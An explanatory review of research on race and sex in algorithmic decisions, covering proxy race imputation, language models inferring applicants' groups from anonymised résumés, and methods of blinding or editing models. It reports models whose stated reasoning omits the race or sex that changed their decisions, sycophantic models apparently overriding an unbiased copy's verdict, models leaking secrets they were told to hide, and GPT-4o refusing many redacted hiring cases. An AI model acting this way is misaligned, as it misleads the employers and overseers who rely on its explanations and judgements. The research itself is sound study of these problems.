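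The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that doctors can use race to predict a disease without knowing why it is predictive. They already use a family history of breast cancer to predict a patient's risk, and Manski thinks the same reasoning applies to race. Better measurements may eventually make race unnecessary, but until then leaving it out makes some decisions worse.

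This is a good reply when the model predicts whether someone has a disease. It is weaker for lung function, because doctors use lung function equations to decide what is normal. If bad air damaged a patient's lungs, an equation that expects people of the patient's race to have weaker lungs may make them look healthy, even if its predictions are accurate. Several hospitals have stopped adjusting kidney estimates for race, partly because of a similar worry that the adjustment might push black patients down the queue for a transplant.

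Race can also help correct other flawed inputs. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family history, which is less reliable for some patients because of past racism. If a patient's grandparents rarely saw a doctor, "no family history of cancer" may mean only that nobody diagnosed it. A model that knows the patient's race can give that answer less weight.

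Using race may also damage trust. Patients may resent a doctor who uses their race, or come to think of races as biologically different. Manski answers that many would accept it if the health benefit were large enough. For diabetes screening, the benefit to black patients is so small that the objection seems decisive. A patient with a 5% risk gains $250 from being screened, so black patients' average gain of 4 cents would disappear if using race deterred one such patient in about 6,000. For Asian patients it would take about one in 30, so the case for using race is much stronger. But a clinic can't easily use race for only one group, and none of these studies measured how many patients it would deter.

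The legal objection is that using race to prevent bias against one group may count as discrimination against another, which Kim discusses in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Yang and Dobbie found that every commonly used criminal-justice algorithm excludes race. They argue that courts should accept their alternative because a defendant's own race is never used in his prediction, but they wrote before the 2023 admissions ruling.

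### Checking for bias without data on race

An organisation that doesn't record race can't directly measure how its decisions affect different races. American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators and lenders estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses.

Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and that an area contains 0.02% of the country's black population and 0.005% of its white population. For each race, the method multiplies the surname share by the area share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being black. A newer version also uses first names.

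*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests what happens when an auditor assigns each person their most likely race and then compares the groups. It uses data on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, each matched to the average car insurance premium for their age, sex and postcode. By reported race, black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

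Mistakes in the labels should make this gap look smaller. Of the people the method labelled black, 74% were black and 22% were white, so the group's average premium should be $2.08 above the true white average. Of those it labelled white, 14% belonged to other groups, which raises that group's average by $0.37. The estimated gap should be $1.71, about a third too small. Xin and colleagues find that estimates for every minority group shrink towards the white majority in the same way, even though the labels were right for 81% of voters overall.

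But comparing actual premiums by imputed race gave a gap of $3.42 between black and white voters, which is too large. The $1.71 calculation assumes that mislabelled people pay what others of their true race pay, but the method tends to assign people the most common race in their area. It therefore mislabels some black people in mostly white areas and some white people in mostly black areas. Since premiums also depend on area, comparing them by imputed race partly compares expensive areas with cheap ones. This problem is probably worse here than in most audits, because race could affect these premiums only through postcode, age and sex.

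For Asian voters, the estimated gap was too small, at $1.77 instead of $2.04. An auditor who has only imputed race can't tell which way the error goes, so the size of the estimated gap can't establish whether a company discriminated. In 2013 American regulators ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million to customers in a case that relied on imputed race.

Making an algorithm fair to the imputed groups, so that its scores have the same distribution in both, doesn't necessarily make it fair to the real groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this with a counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, though they suspect specialists already knew the result.

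In a version with round numbers, there are 100 red people and 100 blue people, with scores from 0 to 100. Eighty reds score below 50 and 20 score above 75. Sixty blues score between 50 and 75 and 40 score above 75. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The best guess is that anyone below 50 is red and anyone above 50 is blue, which is right for 180 of the 200 people.

To make the imputed groups equal, the developer adds 30 points to everyone labelled red and subtracts 20 from everyone labelled blue. Scores in both imputed groups are now spread evenly from 30 to 80, and half of each group scores below 55. But 40 of the actual reds and 60 of the actual blues score below 55. The developer has taken 20 points from each of the 20 high-scoring reds, whom the method mislabelled as blue, and has still overcorrected in favour of the reds as a whole. An audit using the same imputed labels would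 not detect either problem.

Generali Lince and colleagues get better results by using each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of a single guess. Their method doesn't need anyone's true group to make predictions, but someone still has to record some people's true groups for it to learn the probabilities.

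## Can language models tell who an applicant is from an anonymised résumé?

A language model has already learned from ordinary text who tends to speak Tamil or play netball, so it may be able to infer an applicant's group from a résumé with no name on it, even if it was never trained on an employer's past decisions. A model built from tables of past decisions picks up race or sex only if its data link them to the outcome. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) notes that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against black applicants, women and older workers.

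Recovery is a model's ability to name an applicant's group when asked, and use is the group's effect on the model's judgement of that applicant. A model could be very good at recovery without the group affecting its judgement.

Researchers test this by writing nameless versions of one résumé that differ only in cues to ethnicity or sex, such as hobbies. In one conversation they ask a model to guess the applicant's group, and in another they ask it to score the applicant or choose between two. Since the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference in the judgements should come from the cues.

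### What gives an applicant away

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions and had a language model write a plausible but imperfect résumé for each. They then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. This section had 40 versions, five for each sex in four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), which made 4,000 résumés. In one version, a Caucasian man speaks French and Spanish, captained a rugby team and lifts weights. In another, a Malay woman volunteers at youth programmes and cooks family recipes.

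The models inferred applicants' ethnicity and sex with few errors. Tan and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. The table shows the scores for one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, when it had fewer cues.

| Cues on the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Sex (F1) |
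|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.98 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough for the models to infer an applicant's ethnicity. They could infer sex only by combining weaker cues, much as 25 yes-or-no facts that are each unreliable can together identify most people's sex.

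These scores show what a model can do when the cues are strong and someone asks it to guess. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical cues, told the models to guess from stereotypes, and gave them the example of a rugby player who speaks Italian. The cues were also obvious to people, as 32 working professionals in Singapore scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for sex when they saw all four cues.

An employer could easily delete the languages line. Tan and colleagues' results don't show how much this would help, because they always removed languages last and so never tested the other cues on their own. Chen and Xiao (2026) point this out in *Beyond the Name* and run the missing test. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, and every version listed English as the only language. The cues to five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) were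 all in sentences about community work, activities and interests.

Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. With explicit cues they were always right. With the faintest cues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst only 8.6%. Random guessing among five groups would be right 20% of the time, but the models could also answer that they couldn't tell. The results with faint cues are probably the best guide to ordinary résumés, and they depend heavily on the model.

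Some cues come from the software that writes the résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each under 40 different names. The researchers then deleted the names, replaced feminine job titles such as *Beraterin* (consultant) with the standard form *Berater*, and trained a simple statistical classifier to tell from the remaining words whether the name had been a man's or a woman's.

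A classifier correctly identified the applicant's sex in 82.5% of résumés written by ChatGPT, 87.7% of those by Gemini and 67% of those by a smaller model, Qwen 8B, where chance is 50%. The strongest clue was the German word used for "specialist". All three models tended to use *Fachkraft*, which applies to either sex, in women's résumés. In men's, ChatGPT preferred *Fachmann* and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The classifier could hardly tell whether an applicant had a German or a Turkish name, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% across the three models.

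An employer's screening software may not detect these clues. The classifier learned them from hundreds of résumés by the same writer, each labelled with the applicant's sex, and a language model reading one application does not have those examples. Applicants can also avoid the problem by leaving their names out when they ask an AI to write their résumés.

### Do models act on the cues?

In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, 18 models compared each résumé with the extra section to the original without it. A tie counted as half a win, so a model unaffected by the section would give every group a win rate of 50%. Across the 100 jobs, the average win rates were 63% for Chinese versions, 60% for Caucasian ones, 59% for Malay ones and 58% for Indian ones. Every group gained from the section, and the gain was larger than the differences between groups.

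In another test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The average version got it about 30% of the time, whereas all the versions would have tied for the top every time if the section had no effect on the scores. The best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points, with Chinese men ranked highest and Malay women lowest. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, although in the direct comparisons Indian and Malay women ranked above the men.

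The models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups, but they all read the same five versions for each group, and some versions may describe a better candidate. One of the Chinese men was president of a chess club and teaches chess to the elderly. One of the Malay men helps friends maintain their motorcycles and goes to car meetups. An employer might prefer the chess player without caring about ethnicity.

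Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking of ethnic groups in the direct comparisons was similar in jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and the rest, which would be surprising if the activities mattered because they suited particular jobs. They also repeated the comparisons with four models, using résumés that added only a line about languages. The Chinese version still did best with every model. Its lead over the worst group ranged from 0.8 points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini.

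The languages test rules out chess clubs as the explanation, but Mandarin is also a skill. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might value an applicant who speaks it even if the job advertisement doesn't ask for it. The models may have favoured Mandarin speakers for the language rather than for the ethnicity it suggests.

When Chen and Xiao held languages constant, they found almost no effect on judgements. Any common difference between the scores of minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted everyone, so their shortlisting rates could not differ between the groups.

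This doesn't necessarily contradict the Singapore result, because tiny differences in scores can produce visible differences in who comes first. A résumé that scores 84 when the best version scores 85 loses the top place, just as one that scores 50 would. Such small differences matter to an applicant if the employer interviews only the top scorers, but hardly at all if it interviews everyone above 70. The studies also used different models and cues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

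*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides better evidence that models act on an inferred group. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised American résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a particular college's alumni technology network. The line named either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, even though they had been instructed not to discriminate.

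An applicant's college is evidence of more than their race, so Karvonen and Marks also examined the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of invented cases, they found the pattern that distinguished black people from white people, and neutralised it while the models read the résumés. The preference for Howard and Morehouse shrank, which shouldn't have happened if the preference had depended only on the colleges' academic standing.

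### Asking for reasons

Tan and colleagues asked the models for two or three sentences of explanation before each decision, which an employer might hope would make their judgements fairer. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the top-score test. But the gap fell in nine of the 18 models in the comparisons and in eight in the scoring, so the rise could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that explanations don't help than that they do harm.

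A model's explanation may also leave out the reason for its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's stated reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

### Artefacts of the test

Chen and Xiao argue that some apparent bias comes from the way researchers ask the question. In their résumé comparisons, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when allowed to. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever candidate appeared first.

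When forced to choose between minority and Anglo applicants, the models selected minority applicants 39% as often as Anglo ones (a selection-rate ratio of 0.39). If every comparison has one winner, minority applicants won about 28% of the time and Anglo applicants 72%. The difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and Chen and Xiao call it spurious.

That may go too far, because a habit of picking the first candidate cancels out if each pair appears in both orders, so it can't produce a ratio like this by itself. Something in the text must also have influenced the choice, even if the models rated the applicants equally. When an employer has one vacancy and two equal applicants, a weak preference could decide who gets the job. But the ratio would be a very misleading estimate of how often ethnicity outweighs qualifications in a model's choices.

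In the forced comparisons, the models also tended to choose a résumé with an extra section over one without it, even when the section contained no cultural cues. They chose the résumé with the extra section 64.8% of the time when the section was neutral, and 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it suggested a background. A tendency to choose fuller résumés explains why all these figures are above 50%, but not why the neutral version did best. Bias against minorities can't be the whole reason, because the Anglo version also did worse than the neutral one.

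The same preference probably explains much of every group's gain in Singapore. It can't explain the differences between the groups, because they all had the extra section. Tan and colleagues also allowed ties.

### When removing the label seems to work

Other experiments suggest that hiding a group label can be enough to remove a difference in treatment. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each person had a supporting document, a name, and a field that stated their ethnicity. Rozado swapped the ethnicity labels between documents so that neither group had better documents. The models chose white people slightly less often than others, but the association between ethnicity and choice was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When Rozado deleted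 the ethnicity field but kept the names, the difference disappeared.

The result was different for sex. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when a field stated each person's sex and 54.1% when that field was deleted but the names were kept, so about two-thirds of the preference for women remained. The order of the candidates mattered more than their sex, since the models chose the first one 57.2% of the time.

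One likely reason for the contrast is that a first name usually reveals sex, whereas people of different ethnic groups share many common American names. Rozado didn't ask the models to guess ethnicity from the names, so we can't tell whether they failed to infer it or inferred it and didn't use it. The original difference was also so small that its disappearance is weak evidence of how a model with a strong preference would behave.

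In a Japanese experiment reported in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés under men's and women's names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and removing the names removed nearly all of the difference. This is a weaker test of anonymity, even though the result looks more favourable, because only the name differed between the versions, so nothing else could have revealed the applicant's sex. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused to judge 42% of the cases after a privacy filter replaced the names with a placeholder.

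Even when a résumé plainly shows an applicant's group, models differ in how they use that information. Gao and colleagues showed 14 models pairs of applicants who were identical except for distinctively black or white names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points a field experiment had found among large American employers. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured black applicants, by up to 3 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and likewise found an advantage for women and black applicants, but a penalty for disabled applicants.

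If a model favours black applicants, removing names from the résumés it reads would take away their advantage, as anonymity did for minority candidates in the French trial. The American results also don't generalise to other countries. In Singapore, the models favoured the Chinese majority and ranked Malay and Indian applicants last.

### How much should a proxy count?

In all these tests the cues are supposed to be irrelevant, so any use of them counts as a mistake. Outside the laboratory a proxy often carries real information, and ignoring it can also be a mistake. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make a related point about medical models in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* They argue that a model may reveal a patient's group simply because the symptoms it rightly uses are more common in that group.

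Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, therefore compared how much models rely on proxies with how much the evidence warrants. The models chose which of two simulated patients should get priority. Each patient had a list of numbers, some of which determined the true risk. Others, the proxies, tended to be higher in one of two groups, but the models never saw the group itself.

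Wu and Xiao then gave one patient the proxy values that the same patient would have had in the other group, keeping everything else the same. They measured the language model's reliance on the proxies by how much this changed its chance of choosing that patient. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 example patients that the language model saw. The language model over-uses the proxies if it relies on them more than the regression does, and under-uses them if it relies on them less.

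When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance was zero on average, while the language models' reliance was between 21 and 29 percentage points. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more and more predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For every 10 points that the regression's reliance rose, the average reliance of three language models rose by only about half a point. For the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose by nearly 3 points in a repeated test, which was still far too little.

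DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results show why a model's reliance on proxies should be compared with the regression's. Its reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 points when the regression's was 23. The model relied on them far too much in the first case and about the right amount in the second, but a test that recorded only whether decisions changed would give nearly the same result in both.

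Models also under-used proxies. In a version without examples, Wu and Xiao made the proxies predictive and named them after features of neighbourhoods and occupations instead of biological measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then relied on them 10 to 12 points less than the true risk rule warranted, although the numbers were the same. Its training may have discouraged it from using social characteristics. But some of the new names were also confusing. A high "community health index" sounds good, but according to the instructions, higher values meant a sicker patient.

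Part of the over-use seems to come from how the proxies look. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four categories and labelled the categories either as levels 1 to 4 or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The table shows reliance in percentage points.

| | Original numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
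| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Regression | 0 | −5.1 | −5.1 |

The levels and the codes carry the same information, but all four models relied more on the levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. They seem to treat a rising scale as a sign of rising need. (The regression's −5.1 reflects chance patterns in the 80 examples.)

A model that reads numbers this way can disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. So a model that passes a recovery test may still treat groups unequally, and failing the test doesn't prove discrimination. Wu and Xiao suggest starting with ordered fields that vary between groups, such as income bands, credit tiers and area deprivation scores. An easy test is to replace the scale with arbitrary codes and check whether decisions change.

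A small average effect can also hide a strong reaction to one value. In a task based on real hospital records, Wu and Xiao gave patients the insurance type and admission source typical of another racial group, and Claude's choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. But when they switched a patient from private insurance to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and made that difference predictive, Claude's choices moved by 40 points instead of the 10 that their rule warranted.

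A model's accuracy also doesn't show how much it relies on proxies. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by about 2 points, while their reliance on the proxies differed by nearly 17. An employer who chose a screening model for accuracy alone could get one that relies on proxies a little or a lot. The effects may be larger or smaller in hiring, since Wu and Xiao tested only the ranking of patients. They also didn't check whether people misread the same scales.

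## Can a language model disregard what it has been shown?

An employer who doesn't want a language model to use an applicant's race or sex can tell the model to ignore it, remove it from the application, or suppress it inside the model. Telling the model to ignore it is the easiest of these methods and the least reliable.

In the Japanese hiring experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models to disregard the candidate's name and sex, and not to infer sex from the name. Women's average lead fell only from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be chance, whereas deleting the names had nearly eliminated it. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

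Karvonen and Marks tried four wordings of the instruction, and in a bare hiring task all of them brought the racial gap close to zero. The gap came back when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture. Mistral Small, an open-weight model, went from favouring black applicants by about 2 percentage points to favouring them by 11. In commercial models, asking for reasons first closed the gap, but the gap reopened when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tests an instruction on a simple case therefore can't assume it will work in practice.

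*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that telling models to ignore irrelevant context in moral questions didn't consistently reduce its effect, and increased it in some models.

### Pretending not to know

Researchers can't find out what a recruiter who has seen an applicant's race would have decided without seeing it, but they can run a language model both ways. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Yes was always the better answer for the person. Varying the person's sex and race (Asian, black, Hispanic or white) gave 520 versions. Another version of each case left out both facts and referred to the person as "they".

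The study measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The table shows the average distance between a model's answer when it saw race and sex and its answer to the redacted case. Qwen2.5-7B is a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1 is a larger commercial one.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
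| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 can move the chance of a yes from 50% to 98%. But it can also move it from 98% to 99.96%, so a large distance doesn't always mean a different decision.

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though the first three partly reduced the average differences between groups. For example, suppose a model's blind answer is 0 for everyone, and seeing race changes it to +1 for one group and −1 for the other. An instruction that moves both groups to +3 removes the gap but leaves every answer three times as far from the blind one. Something like this seems to have happened, since both models became more likely to say yes when told to ignore race and sex.

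Some of the extra distance may come from the new wording rather than from race or sex, because the blind answers were given to the ordinary question. But wording alone can't explain why some gaps between men and women reversed. In a case about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction and women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's sex. Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

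When the models received the redacted version in the same conversation, neither showed a significant difference between groups. Their answers were still far from the blind ones, so the earlier text, or the request to forget it, was affecting them.

### Consulting a blinded copy

For human evaluators, self-blinding means choosing not to see certain information. Christian and Mazor use the term for a model that has already seen the information but can send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer.

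Qwen used this option 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and sex, but both almost never used it when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were also incomplete. With the instruction to ignore race and sex, 78% of Qwen's requests and 33% of GPT-4.1's still contained "he" or "she".

For the main test, Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted cases themselves and gave each model the answer from a copy of itself that had seen only the redacted case. The models usually adopted that answer. Under each of the first three instructions, their final answers were closer to the blind answers than they were with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

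This success is less surprising than it sounds, because any model that repeats its copy's answer will match the blind answer. An employer with a redacted file could send it directly to the model, which would cost less and give the model no chance to override the blind answer. Self-blinding is more useful in an ordinary conversation, where the user has already mentioned the fact and nobody is there to remove it. It also leaves a record of what the copy saw and whether the model followed the copy's advice.

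### Siding with the user

Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. To avoid this, a model must disregard which opinion is the user's. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, and always gave the models both sides' full accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's.

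Labelling a side as the user's moved Qwen's preference towards it by an average of 16.1 log-odds, and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 despite instructions. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user when told to ignore which side was the user's. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9.

The blinded copies saw the parties only under labels such as Person D and Person Q. Their answers reduced sycophancy far more than instructions did, but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%.

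Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it. This conclusion may be too strong, because the same pattern would appear without anything like intent if the user's label still biased a model towards the user while it weighed the copy's answer.

### Proxies that survive redaction

A blinded copy still receives any proxies that the redaction leaves in. Suppose a model approves 68% of applicants who list Howard and 60% of those who list Georgetown, and that the difference is due to the race each college suggests. If the redaction removes the name and the race field but leaves the college, the copy will also approve 68% and 60%. A model that follows its copy perfectly therefore keeps the whole gap, even though its distance from the blind answer is zero.

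To remove the proxies as well, someone has to recognise them. Models that left "he" and "she" in their requests are unlikely to notice that a hobby or a list of languages reveals an applicant's group. Like a blinded human evaluator, the copy also can't correct for a test's known bias against one group.

### Secrets that shape the writing

A fact that a model is told to hide can also affect what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

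The secret word never appeared in a story, but the reader still picked it correctly between 64% and 79% of the time for five of the seven models. For example, one story written with the secret "lighthouse" was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right slightly less than half the time, which suggests that these models avoided ideas related to the secret.

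A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme associated with the word, made most models do the same. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at ninety. With GPT-5.4, the reader picked the correct story only 9% of the time, so reversing the reader's choice every time would have been right 91% of the time. The stronger instruction did protect the exact word. Readers given 20 guesses found it in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

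Avoidance can reveal a secret for the same reason that silence about pay can. Under the stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when the secret was something else. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew its habits could have inferred the secret from the absence of a lighthouse.

The leak depends on how much freedom the model has. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because some models told the same joke whatever the secret was, and in five-paragraph essays only one of the five models tested clearly leaked. A yes-or-no hiring decision allows even less freedom, so these results don't show that a model told to ignore race will act on it. They are more relevant to an employer who has a model read full applications and write "neutral" summaries for recruiters. The summaries might contain new proxies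 for whatever the model was supposed to leave out, though Holtzman and West tested only single-word secrets.

One possible explanation is that a model has to process a forbidden idea to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention things such as knives. The forbidden ideas remained detectable in the models' internal activity, even when the instruction described them without naming them. The one model whose writing they analysed never used the forbidden words, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden idea than text written without the instruction. The study doesn't show that the internal activity caused this shift.

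### Fair answers with race still inside

To suppress a fact inside a language model, researchers must first find how the model represents it. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. To find how it represents race, researchers feed in texts about people of two races, average the lists for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get what is called a direction.

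Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the lists averaged (6, 3) for black applicants and (2, 3) for white applicants. The difference is (4, 0), so the race direction involves only the first number. Adding some of that difference to a white applicant's list makes it more like a black applicant's. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and a direction usually combines many of them.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such a direction in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. They gave it 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively black or white. It approved 27.27% of the white-name applications and 27.13% of the black-name ones. But inside the model, the average difference between the groups kept growing until the last of the 48 layers, where it almost vanished.

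To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they took 32 white-name applications that the model had approved and pushed their lists towards the black average. In some middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Few decisions changed when they pushed approved black-name applications towards the white average, or refused applications of either kind towards the other group's average. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, decisions on black-name applications were easier to flip.

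The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the groups. That difference is about 1% of the size of a typical list, so the push was about 40% of that size, far more than a name would produce. In a comparison test, pushes based on names from the same race had much less effect, but they were also weaker because the differences between those names were smaller. Equally large pushes in the opposite direction had little effect, which is better evidence that race mattered.

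The experiment shows that the model could act on race, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Still, a model that has the information and doesn't use it may start to when its prompt or training changes. Tripathy and Buckmann produced racial gaps in approvals by changing the instructions or retraining a tiny part of the model. Karvonen and Marks produced gaps in hiring just by adding a company description. An employer can therefore learn little from an audit of a model's decisions about how the same model will behave with a different prompt.

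*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in hiring. Internal signals that influence hiring decisions differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

### What removing a direction costs

Karvonen and Marks removed the difference by moving every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the two-number example, this sets the first number to 4 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. They did this for race and sex at every layer and for every piece of text. The method resembles Pope and Sydnor's fix for regressions, which gives everyone the same group label.

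In the edited open-weight models, gaps in interview rates fell from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. Unlike deleting a name, the edit can also reduce the effect of race when a model infers it from other details, as it did with the colleges Howard and Morehouse.

The edit slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
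| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A simpler edit, which set everyone's position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed the share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

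Karvonen and Marks tested only black and white applicants and only men and women. Covering more groups may require removing more directions, which can reduce accuracy further. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) found that removing 50 directions generally narrowed the gaps between groups most, but that removing 24 often gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy.

The method also works less well for some biases than for others. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), suppressing the relevant directions corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors that sycophancy and similar biases had caused, and introduced errors in up to 10% of the answers that had been right.

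A model may be able to stereotype a group less and still recognise it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B. This reduced the model's stereotypes about which races and sexes do which jobs, and the model could still tell which group a name suggested. But when they chose features in the same way for a task about education, switching those features off increased bias.

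All these edits require access to a model's internal numbers. An employer that uses GPT or Claude over the internet doesn't have that access, so it can only change what the model reads or ask the company that runs the model to make the edit.

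## What do AI models work out when developers withhold facts from them?

A developer who doesn't trust a language model to disregard a fact can try to withhold that fact instead. Some developers remove hazardous knowledge from a model's training text. Developers also have models give advice without any information about the user, and test them without revealing that the conversation is a test.

An employer guesses at a hidden criminal record because a bad hire would cost money. A language model may have no comparable stake, but training can still teach it to guess missing facts, because a good guess often makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

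### Knowledge left out of training

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a fact that none of its training documents stated. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, on about 5,000 distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and none of the known cities was within 2,000 km of it. They disguised four other cities in the same way. When they asked the model to name a disguised city, it was right 56% of the time on average.

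The distances were enough to locate the city. One distance from a known place puts the city on a circle around that place, a second distance narrows it down to two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. Locating the city also helped the model with its training task, since anyone who knows where a city is can estimate its distance from anywhere else.

The results were weaker when the hidden pattern was more complicated, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

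In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld facts that their models did not work out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) after removing every document that contained two or more terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. The models' general knowledge didn't suffer, but they did no better than chance on questions about the missing biology when the format didn't let them compare the possible answers.

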